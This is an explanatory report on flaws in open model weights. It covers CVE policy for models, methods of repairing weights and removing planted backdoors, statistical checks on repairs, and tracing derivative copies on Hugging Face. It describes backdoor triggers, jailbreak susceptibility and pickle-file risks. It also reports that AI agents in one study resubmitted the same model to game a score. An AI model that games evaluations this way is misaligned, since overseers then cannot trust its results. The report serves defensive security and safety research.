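Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), products that share vulnerable code share one identifier, while products with separately written code should normally have separate ones. A scanner looking for the identifier for the LLaMA-Factory flaw will therefore miss the related flaw in ms-swift.

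### Can a flaw in the weights have a CVE identifier?

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The organisations that assign identifiers, called CVE Numbering Authorities, often do so for their own products.

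Several of the program's rules could allow identifiers for flaws in weights. A numbering authority may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI. It should assign one whether or not a repair exists, and if it is still unsure after a reasonable effort, it should assign one anyway.

Other rules exclude many model flaws. A problem without a security impact should not count, which probably rules out flattery, most invented facts and ordinary template errors. Bypassing a detector should not count either, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. By analogy, the case for counting a jailbreak would be stronger if the developer had promised that the model would block a particular kind of request. The developer's claims would then matter, as they do in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

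Under the rules, general-purpose malicious code may not receive an identifier, but a product that someone has modified to add a backdoor may. Pluto Security cites a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which contained a program for stealing passwords and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It would probably count as malware, whereas a secretly altered copy of Gemma 4 could qualify as a modified product. Someone who has downloaded either one needs a way to find the file and remove it.

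### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most identifiers proposed for models describe flaws outside the model. NVIDIA blames the file format or the loading framework if a model file runs code when a program loads it, and the service if an attacker copies a model through unlimited queries. It treats jailbreaks and leaked training data the same way, arguing that the model only calculates outputs from its weights and that the application should control who can query it and what users receive.

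NVIDIA compares this to a database that correctly carries out a harmful query, where the mistake is in the application that passed the query on without checking it. NVIDIA would ask whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users. In almost all cases, it answers no to both. An identifier saying that a model can be jailbroken would add little, since other models can be jailbroken too.

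NVIDIA makes an exception for a backdoor that someone plants through poisoned training data. The affected weights are then a distinct file that users can track, and the harmful behaviour is reproducible. Even in this case, NVIDIA thinks checking where the data and files came from is often a better answer.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this question. It sells the processors that many models run on and publishes its own models, so identifiers for models would mean more work for the company and more public entries against its products. But it also publishes AI frameworks, and its proposal would leave NVIDIA responsible for their flaws.

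The CVE Program's AI Working Group has taken a similar direction. Zafran, the security company where Zaban and Shani work, reports in *No CVE, No Problem* that the group formed in August 2024. Zafran says the group's early view was that a prompt injection should generally not receive an identifier if it only gets past a detector, but could qualify if it exposes personal data or hidden functions.

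The CVE Board (2025) discussed the group's draft playbook on 1 October 2025. The draft covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models. The group asked the Board for comments, and the participants were considering whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

### The case for identifying particular weights

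NVIDIA's argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share, but less so for a flaw specific to one model. Most language models can memorise some training data, for example, but only certain models will reveal a particular person's medical record. If the developer removes the record and trains a new version, users need to know which versions still contain it. A filter in each application can help, but the application's maintainer first has to learn that the model needs one.

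NVIDIA also describes CVE identifiers as a way to track separate, fixable weaknesses. The CVE Program uses fixability to decide whether two problems get one number or two, but it does not require that a fix exist. At the CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, the security researcher Jerry Gamblin described CVE as a solution to a naming problem. A name would be useful even for a backdoor with no known fix, because people could stop using the affected weights.

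Deciding what the name should cover is harder. A CVE record must identify at least one product, for example by its supplier, name, version and date. "Gemma 4" is too vague, since Google changed the files without changing the name. A repository and its exact revision would be much more precise. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software, already requires participants to identify a product by its repository or download and to give the affected versions as precisely as possible.

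Derivatives make the record longer and less certain. If weights counted as code when identifiers are assigned, an original model and its unmodified mirrors could share one. A fine-tuned version might have lost the flaw or kept it, and quantising could change how often it appears. The CVE Program allows a record to list a product as "unknown" while someone investigates, and listing derivatives this way would be more honest than declaring them all faulty. If there are thousands of them, however, most might stay listed as unknown for years.

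The supplier also often makes the first decision. If it is a numbering authority for the affected product, anyone seeking an identifier must normally ask it first. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, the case moves to a higher authority. MITRE can assign an identifier if the supplier has no numbering authority of its own. Most volunteers who upload quantised models would be in that position, so their files can receive identifiers without the uploaders joining the CVE Program.

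### A public notice about every classifier

In March 2020, CERT/CC took a much broader approach and published a notice, VU#425163, about a weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can change an input slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label of the attacker's choice. In practice, this can make a speech recogniser write down the wrong words, or a car's driving system change lanes because of stickers on the road.

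CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended protecting the surrounding system and training models on deliberately altered inputs, which makes attacks harder but does not stop them all. The notice listed no vendors because it did not concern any particular product, and according to its vendor information, CERT/CC had notified none.

The notice is a precedent for giving a public number to a flaw in machine learning without waiting for a repair. It also supports NVIDIA's point about general weaknesses. A company could read the advice and test its classifiers, but a scanner could not use the notice to tell a vulnerable product from a safe one. CERT/CC warned that vendors often do not disclose which learning algorithm they use, so a customer might not know whether the notice applied.

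Identifiers therefore make most sense for flaws tied to particular files, such as a backdoor, tampered weights or leaked private data. General susceptibility to jailbreaks is better handled through guidance for everyone who runs a model. Some cases will fall in between, such as a short phrase that reliably gets past one model's refusals, and these would still require judgement.

### What users lose without an identifier

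Other organisations can use a flaw's common number to identify affected software. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) names the Diffusers library and marks every version below 0.38.0 as affected, in a form that software can read. Red Hat used the same number to publish the status of its own products, and by 6 October 2026 it had marked 17 entries as fixed, one as affected and 321 as unaffected. GitLab, which makes software development tools, offers a scanner that can find the Transformers flaw among a project's dependencies.

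Without an identifier, users have to work out for themselves which reports describe the same flaw. One person may report a strange answer from a quantised copy while another describes the original model's flaw in different words, neither knowing that the problem is the same. A company has to search model cards and forum threads to learn which revision is faulty. Its security software has raised no alert, so the period it usually allows for repairing serious vulnerabilities may never begin.

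Other reference numbers can fill some of the gap. GitHub's advisories have their own numbers, as do CERT/CC's notices, so a flaw can have a public name without a CVE identifier. A scanner can use that name only if the entry also lists the affected files in a form the scanner can match. Participants in the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 complained that inconsistent product names already make this matching difficult for ordinary software. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended package URLs, which are standard addresses that identify a component's source, and suggested including them in inventories. A model's inventory entry would need to point to the original repository and revision, even if the company had downloaded a renamed 4-bit copy from somebody else.

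## Repairing a model's weights

Once a tester has ruled out the application, loader, file format and template, the weights are the remaining possible source of the flaw. A programmer can correct a faulty template by rewriting a line, but the weights are just numbers. An eight-billion-parameter model has eight billion of them, and a typical design uses almost all of them to calculate each word of an answer. Nobody chose these numbers individually; training adjusted them together, in many small steps, to make the model's output fit the data better.

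CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn and Hoffman's paper, gives this as the reason flaws in machine learning are hard to pinpoint. They are also hard to repair without side effects, because different behaviours depend on the same weights. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) describe patterns in a model's internal calculations linked to refusing, in *PatchBench*. Weakening such a pattern can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, while strengthening it can make the model refuse harmless ones too.

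The developer's main options are listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Repair | What goes in | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or new instructions | A program that checks text, or a few sentences added to each prompt | Nothing in the weights | A little extra computing on every request |
| Further training | Prompts that cause the flaw, with good answers, plus ordinary prompts | Many weights slightly, or a new adapter | Minutes to days of training, plus tests |
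| Editing | One fact or behaviour to change | A few selected weights | Little computing, but someone must find the right weights |
| Unlearning | Examples of what the model should forget | Many weights | Similar to further training |
| Retraining | Corrected training data | All the weights | A new training run and a full set of tests |

### Filters, instructions and learned prefixes

A filter is a separate program that checks the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. The developer can release one without knowing why the model fails. Filters miss some harmful text and block some harmless text, and connecting one badly can cause new problems, as in the OLMo exercise. A filter protects only the people who keep it running. Anyone who has the weights can keep the unrepaired version or train the old behaviour back into a repaired one.

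Adding new instructions takes even less work, but it may achieve little. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Generate safe responses" to prompts known to make models produce toxic text, but this made only a marginal difference.

They had much better results with a learned prefix, a block of 50 artificial "words" that the software places before every prompt. Each "word" is a list of numbers, which training adjusts while leaving the model's weights alone. For Llama 2 7B, the prefix adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. A comparable adapter is roughly 200 times larger.

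To train the prefix, Arif and colleagues needed a second model that was already safer. They first trained the prefix to make the flawed model imitate the safer model's answers. They then trained it on pairs of answers, one from each model, to make the flawed model more likely to give the safer model's answer than its own. They discarded pairs if the two answers were about equally toxic or if even the better one was unsafe. The prefix substantially reduced toxicity, and it brought gender bias close to that of a model debiased with other researchers' methods. This approach can't fix a flaw that every available model has. A prefix also has to suit the model it is attached to, so owners of fine-tuned versions would need to test it again.

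### Further training on the failure

The most common way to change the weights is to continue training on examples of the flaw. The developer collects prompts that cause it, writes or generates the answers the model should have given, and trains the model to give them. Training on these examples alone can damage everything else the model does, so developers usually add a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

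L(θ) = F(θ) + λK(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for the total loss. F is the loss on the flaw, which falls as the model gives the desired answers higher probability. K measures how much the model has changed on prompts it already handled well. A common choice for K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

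The weight λ sets the trade-off between removing the flaw and preserving the model's other behaviour. If λ is close to zero, training removes the flaw even if this badly damages other behaviour, while a very large λ leaves the model almost unchanged, with the flaw still in place.

In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving out parts of this formula. They planted backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B that made it answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, usually the phrase "Current year: 2026". Their F trained the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without the trigger. Their K had two parts, one for harmless prompts and one for harmful prompts without the trigger, each with a weight of 1. The table gives the range across five kinds of backdoor. Accuracy is how often the model correctly judges whether a sentence is positive or negative.

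| Training | Attacks that still worked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95–99% | 94–95% |
| Full formula | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| F only (λ = 0) | 1–5% | 49% |
| K only | 92–98% | 92–93% |
| Full formula with λ = 2 | 1–3% | 82–93% |
| Full formula without triggered examples | 88–96% | 92–93% |

Using F alone nearly removed the backdoor, but the model then did no better than chance on a task it had done well. Using K alone preserved both the model's abilities and the backdoor. Doubling λ should have protected accuracy further, but accuracy fell to 82% and 84% for two of the backdoors. The theory gives the general direction of the trade-off, but a developer still has to test several values of λ.

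The bottom row matters most for anyone handling a report. It shows that training the model to refuse ordinary harmful requests barely affected the backdoor, because none of the training examples contained the trigger.

Most flaws have no trigger, so a repair has to work across many different prompts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such flaws, including jailbreaks, invented claims and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 designed the repairs and tested them on open-weight models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods built training examples from the flawed model's own output.

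Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions. They also kept one test per flaw hidden from the agents. For all ten flaws, the leading repair did better than the original model on the hidden test, but the gains were partial. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

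Repairing one flaw can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite research in which training a model to answer consistently reinforced its existing bad tendencies. When they moved on to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore worked on all ten flaws together and rejected repairs that significantly worsened any of them. After about 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 had used about 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

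This suggests that further training can take few resources once a good test for the flaw exists. The evidence comes from a study with Anthropic's staff on Anthropic's model, and the audit covered only the ten flaws. The researchers also didn't check whether the repairs survive extensive later training on other tasks, which many downstream users do.

### Removing a planted backdoor

The developer can train a backdoor away much more easily if the trigger is known. Gao and colleagues start from one reported prompt and the unsafe answer it produced, without being told which words are the trigger or whether there is one. Their method has four steps:

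1. For each token in the prompt, calculate how strongly a small change to it would affect the probability of the unsafe answer.
2. Divide the tokens into a high group and a low group. The high group is the suspected trigger.
3. Insert the suspected trigger at varying positions in 150 harmful requests and pair each with a refusal. Add the same requests without the trigger, and 150 harmless prompts.
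4. Train an adapter on these examples with the full formula.

Between 81% and 91% of the tokens in the high group belonged to the trigger. Including a few words from outside the trigger did little harm, because K kept the model's behaviour on harmless prompts the same. Across five kinds of backdoor and four tasks, the share of attacks that worked on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91–99% to 0–5%, while task accuracy fell by at most five percentage points. On the sentence-judging task, 92–97% of attacks still worked after ordinary further training.

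The method works only if the report includes the trigger, so the finder has good reason to give the developer the complete prompt. The method can also leave a second backdoor in place. When Gao and colleagues planted two independent triggers, they needed a second round of repair to remove them, even though the report included both.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) address a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. They plant a second, dummy backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears. This mostly removes the hidden backdoor along with the dummy. Their explanation is that backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal calculations in similar ways, even when one trigger is a nonsense word and the other is a Shakespearean writing style.

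In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair reduced successful backdoor attacks from 84% to 1% when the trigger was a nonsense word, from 93% to 7% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 78% to 2% when it was a particular sentence structure. The model's general helpfulness score rose slightly. In Mistral 7B, the backdoors also nearly vanished, but helpfulness fell from about 4.6 out of 10 to between 4.0 and 4.2. One of the five rival methods tested on Llama cut successful attacks with the nonsense word to 8% but reduced helpfulness from 5.3 to 1.6, which would make the model close to useless.

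The defender has to guess correctly what the hidden backdoor makes the model do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who design a backdoor to avoid it.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar repair to models that write by filling in hidden words instead of adding one word after another. After a search had identified the trigger, training on 512 ordinary prompts reduced the average success rate of attacks from 95% to 1%, and average answer quality hardly changed. In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they could check the result against the real trigger, which a developer who only suspects a backdoor cannot do.

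### Editing and unlearning

Editing changes only a small, chosen set of weights. Researchers developed the best-known methods, ROME and MEND, to correct single facts, such as the name of a country's president. ROME is faster than further training, so it would be the obvious choice if a flaw were confined to one part of the model.

Editing a model's weights apparently does not remove backdoors. When Gao and colleagues tried the editing methods ROME and MEND on their backdoored models, 92–97% of attacks on the sentence-judging task still worked after ROME and 95–99% after MEND, almost the same as before. They argue that the edits are too narrow for a behaviour that spreads across the network. The comparison is a little unfair, because neither method was designed to remove backdoors and Gao and colleagues were promoting their own method. Editing may work better as part of a larger repair. To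 defend against jailbreaks, the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues combined further training with edits to the direction in the model's calculations linked to refusing.

Unlearning starts from examples of what the model should no longer produce, such as a private medical record, and trains the model to make that output less likely. Training can always push the likelihood lower, and doing so can damage related knowledge. Unlearning therefore has an even greater need than other training for a term in the objective that preserves what else the model knows. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove or change substantially once a model has absorbed it. A model might stop reciting the record when asked directly but still reveal it when the question is worded differently.

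BAERASER, the unlearning method that Gao and colleagues tested, gave uneven results. On the sentence-judging task, 78–97% of attacks still worked. Its best result was on a mathematics task, where it cut the share of attacks that worked from 91% to 19%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

### Retraining on corrected data

The most thorough repair is to find the training data that caused the flaw, delete or correct it, train again and test the result as a new model. OpenAI said it left a known bug in GPT-3 because of the cost of retraining.

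Evidence is mixed on whether corrected data would fix a particular flaw. Casper and colleagues report that removing documents about whole scientific fields can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. Removing data works less well for simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or for narrow scientific topics. Other researchers found it ineffective when they tried it with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

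Screening the data can take far less computing power than training the model. Casper and colleagues cite a method that used less than 1% as much, although it also threw out many harmless documents. The larger risk is that the developer may discover a screening mistake only at the end of a long training run and then have to start again.

If the flaw came from the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse requests, the developer can return to the weights from before those stages and repeat only that part of the training. This still takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues give about 300,000 pairs of answers for the open model Tülu 3 and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for the chat version of Llama 2.

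### Side effects that general tests miss

Developers often check a repaired model on a broad exam such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A steady score shows that the model can still answer questions on subjects such as history and chemistry, but the exam does not test whether the model now refuses harmless questions, such as how a fire extinguisher works, because they contain a word like "fire".

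Canesse and colleagues built a test for this kind of damage. They collected 400 harmful requests that eight open-weight models had answered, 50 for each model. For each request, they generated 19 variants with the same intent, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. They also generated 10 harmless prompts that shared the request's structure or alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the original and all 19 variants while still answering the 10 harmless prompts.

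They tested four methods of steering, which adjusts a model's internal calculations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The numbers therefore do not tell us how much damage further training would do, but developers can apply the same test to any repair. These are some of the results, before and after:

| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU, points |
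|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, AlphaSteer | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, CAST | 18% → 59% | 99% → 77% | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, AST | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 |
| Mistral 7B, AdaSteer | 32% → 77% | 99% → 96% | −11.9 |

Developers need to test a repaired model on both a general exam such as MMLU and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a repair can pass one test and fail the other. After repair with CAST, Llama's MMLU score was acceptable, but the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Mistral repaired with AdaSteer still answered almost all of them but lost nearly 12 points on MMLU.

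A repair can also destroy a model's watermark, a hidden signature that some developers add so they can recognise copies later. Tests of the model's answers would not reveal the loss. *BackFlush* (2026) compares seven existing methods of removing backdoors and proposes two new versions. Five of the existing methods and one of the new versions destroyed the watermark, which would make the repaired model harder to trace.

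### Checking that the repair worked

Suppose a developer tests a repaired model on 300 independent prompts of the kind that used to trigger the flaw, and it handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. That still allows for up to about 10,000 failures in a million similar uses.

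When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit. Showing that a flaw occurs less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. Iwahana and colleagues measured attacks on only 99 prompts, so their 1% failure rate reflects a single failure, and the true rate could be almost 5%.

The developer should also run the same test on the original model. If the flaw appeared in only 1 in 1,000 uses, the unrepaired model would pass 300 trials without a failure 74% of the time, so a clean result would be very little evidence that the repair worked. If the flaw appeared in 3% of uses, the unrepaired model would almost never pass.

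The calculation holds only if the trials are independent. Running three prompts 100 times each gives a good estimate for those three prompts but little information about others. Three hundred rewordings from one template are not much better, because they may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

Testing a repair on prompts from the original report makes it look better than it is. The developer has usually trained on those prompts or adjusted the repair until the model handled them correctly, so the model may have learned the examples and not the general lesson. Chen and colleagues found that repairs designed against a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. The prompts were also selected because the model failed on them, so if its answers vary from run to run, it will get some of them right next time even if nobody has changed it.

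Choosing the best of many attempted repairs has a similar effect. The agents in that study tried about 150 repairs for each flaw, and the researchers warn that the top score is partly luck. Some agents exploited this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts the researchers confirmed.

A fair test therefore uses prompts that nobody saw while designing the repair, and the developer runs it once, after choosing the final version. Ideally, a different person writes the prompts. Even then, the 1% limit applies only to uses that resemble the test. An attacker looks for prompts that still work and keeps reusing them, so attacks may succeed far more often than the test suggests.

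## Finding the copies and fine-tunes that have the flaw

Once the developer has a repair, someone has to find the copies that need it. No register lists them, so the search relies on partial sources, such as parent models declared on the model hub, file fingerprints and public code. These show which models probably descend from the flawed one. But a descendant may have lost the flaw, so the searcher has to test it before calling it faulty.

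### Declared parents

The easiest place to start is the hub's "base_model" tags. The searcher lists every model tagged as a child of the flawed one, then does the same for each model on that list until no new names appear. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, describes one such family, that of an IBM Granite 3.1 model with 146 declared derivatives. Eighteen were direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Only two of the 18 had children of their own, but through them the family reached five generations, and some other families reached nearly 40.

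The search misses any fine-tune whose owner left out the tag. It also misses any models descended from that fine-tune, even if their owners all filled in the tag. The tag names only the parent's repository, not the revision, so it doesn't show whether the owner downloaded the files before or after a correction.

The tags cover only part of the hub. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between fine-tunes and their parents among 1.86 million models, or about one link for every ten models. The link count excludes adapters, quantised copies and merges, and includes only relationships that owners had logged. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged, and found a declared parent for 3,765 (22%) of them. A model without a tag may be an original or a derivative whose owner declared nothing.

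A model card may name the parent even if the tag is missing. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a card, whereas *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% had none. The figures may differ because researchers count cards with nothing useful in them differently. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), an analysis of about 800,000 models, found that 36% had no card and that about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, about one in five, had a card that named the actual parent. Many cards named only the original model at the top of the family, which is enough to trace a flaw in the original but not one that a fine-tune further down introduced.

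People who work with models also have trouble tracing where they came from. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models on Hugging Face and 31.4% of those who use them in GitHub projects had been able to trace the lineage of models they wanted to reuse. 40% of the publishers and 45% of the users said one obstacle was that creators had not documented the base model.

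Researchers can fill some of the gaps by hand. *Model Maps* (2026) uses public technical reports to record the lineage of 15 model families. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four annotators recorded details missing from the hub's data and model cards, including whether a model came from another one. This is feasible for well-known models but hardly feasible for hundreds of thousands of uploads by volunteers.

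### Exact copies

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one bit produces a different one. If the developer publishes the hashes of the flawed files, owners can calculate the hashes of their own files and look for a match. A match means that the owner's file has the flaw. This works even if someone has renamed the files or moved them to a private server.

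Matching file hashes finds mirrors and forgotten downloads but misses most derivatives, because fine-tuning, merging and quantising all produce new weight files. An adapter's own file is also new, but the unchanged base model it needs can still match. Saving the same numbers in a different file format also changes the hash, but a searcher can then compare the models one tensor at a time, as researchers did with two versions of Mistral's 7B base model.

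If an uploader corrects only the chat template inside a GGUF file, the file's hash changes. Someone searching for the flawed weights by the old hash would then miss this copy, even though its weights are the same.

### Code, packages and applications

Many programs load a model by its repository name, so searching public code for that name can find them. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the full names of the models in their study and found Python files containing them in 194,674 repositories. Some matches in such a search will be comments or lists, so they also compared the code with 8,968 known ways of loading a model. This confirmed actual use in 167,959 repositories, or 86%.

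Code search misses programs that build the model's name only at run time and programs that load the weights from a local folder with an unrelated name.

Package and container records let a searcher look beyond source code to the software people install. If a repository refers to the flawed model and has a published container image, the image may contain the model. The searcher has to inspect the image to be sure, since some programs download the model only when they start.

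Private copies don't appear in any of these records. A company that keeps its code and models on its own servers has to search them itself, and it will do so only if it hears about the flaw and knows which files to look for.

### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues used tags, code search and package records to follow 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face by January 2026. The scanner looks for files that can run code when a model loads, hidden changes to its architecture, and unsafe operations while it runs.

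| Where they looked | Flagged models that appeared there | What they appeared in |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Packages from GitHub projects | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Declared fine-tunes on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Nguyen and colleagues' main example is the sentiment classifier that had reached the container images of five software projects. They call it lxyuan/distilbert-student, but a searcher would need the repository's full name, lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student. The model had more than 655,000 downloads. They found 594 references to it in 449 repositories, as well as 82 hosted applications that used it. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source project that uses the model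 in its Hugging Face plugin and publishes container images built from that code.

The classifier's 24 declared derivatives accounted for 11,925 downloads, more than half of the 22,963 downloads for all 419 derivatives in the study. Only four of the 24 had moved to SafeTensors, a format that stores numbers and can't run code. The others still used PyTorch's older .bin format, which relies on pickle.

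Several of these derivatives triggered warnings about their pickle files, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have spread to them. The old pickle format alone doesn't prove this, because fine-tuning software normally writes a new file, so malicious instructions in the original model's file would not automatically end up in the derivative's. Somebody would have to inspect each file to find out, and the scanner had not checked most of the 24.

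The missing scans also affect the figures for the whole study. The scanner had flagged 43 of the 419 derivatives, or about 10%, but the true share with a flaw could be much higher because unscanned derivatives count as unflagged. The 10% figure is also not the rate at which derivatives inherit a flaw, since a parent and child that are both flagged may have different flaws.

The counts of code references need similar caution. The most referenced model, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. A reference shows that a developer wrote the model's name in the code, but the program may never load it. A scanner's flag doesn't prove an attack either, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that they did not confirm any exploitation.

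Nguyen and colleagues came closer to measuring the risk by examining how a smaller group of projects loaded 289 flagged models. They found 553 places where the code would open a model without protection against the problem the scanner had flagged. In 261 of these places, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard for pickle files. This is better evidence of danger than a model's name appearing in the code, although the researchers analysed the code without running it.

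The study probably misses many copies because it covers only GitHub and Hugging Face and finds derivatives only through declared tags. The scanner also doesn't check for poisoned training data, so these numbers don't measure how far a backdoor or an unwanted behaviour in the weights has spread.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

If the tag is missing and the files have changed, the searcher can compare the models' weights directly. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close enough to them that the searcher can detect the connection, whereas models trained separately start from different random weights.

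*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that calculates how likely the observed similarity between two models would be if they had started from independent random weights. The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The test still worked when one of the models had been fine-tuned for a long time. A second version can handle deliberate disguises and changes of architecture, but it does not give exact probabilities.

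A positive result doesn't show which model came first, or even that one descends from the other, since two fine-tunes of the same parent are also related. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* uses a score calculated from the weights. In one type of layer, this score moves almost steadily in one direction during fine-tuning, so it can help tell parent from child.

Both methods need the weights of both models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that only needs to send prompts to the models, so it can also examine a model inside an online service. It works as follows:

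1. Choose a set of short random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be a bad choice, since almost any model would continue it with "be".
2. Give each prompt to the suspected parent and the suspected child, and record the first token that each produces.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two models agree.
4. Compare the suspected child with several unrelated "control" models in the same way. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, it probably descends from that parent.

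The agreement in the third step is

μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where T is the number of prompts, f(xⱼ) is the suspected parent's next token for prompt xⱼ, and g(xⱼ) is the suspected child's. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the two models agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts, so that μ is 0.62, while the closest control agrees with the suspected child on only 410. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

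No fixed value of μ proves descent. A model may agree with its parent almost all the time after light fine-tuning, but much less after heavy changes. The controls show how much agreement to expect from unrelated models, so badly chosen controls can make the result unreliable.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It found 80–90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it identified were correct. It can miss a derivative that has been extensively retrained, and it can wrongly link two models trained on similar data. The researchers did not evaluate it against owners who deliberately try to hide a model's origin.

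These results would probably be worse in a search of a whole hub, where almost all models are unrelated to the flawed one. Suppose a searcher tests 100,000 models, of which 500 are descendants, with a test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The search would find 425 descendants and wrongly flag 995 other models, so only about 30% of the flagged models would be descendants. Such a test is more useful for checking a short list, such as models with the same architecture and vocabulary as the flawed one.

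### Whether a descendant still has the flaw

Related models often share weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), using 75 base models of one billion parameters each. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, and then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on the resulting 150 models. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between the prompts' success rates, where 1 would mean that the rates rose and fell together perfectly.

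Two models made from the same base had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 if the developer had trained the base models separately on the same data, and to 0.779 if the data also differed. Sharing base weights therefore mattered much more than sharing training data. The pattern in a model's responses to 50 random prompts was enough to identify its base among all 75 in 98% of cases.

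Even these closely related models did not have identical weaknesses. Chang and colleagues looked for the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on each model. It was the same template in 67% of pairs with a shared base, compared with 27% of pairs whose bases came from separate training runs on the same data. Ordinary fine-tunes are trained on different data for different purposes, so they probably have less in common than the models in this experiment. The results may also not hold for models with more than a billion parameters.

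Fine-tuning can also add a flaw that the parent did not have. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the new data contains nothing harmful. They also found that safety test results varied a surprising amount with trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A good result for one fine-tune is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both owners used similar data.

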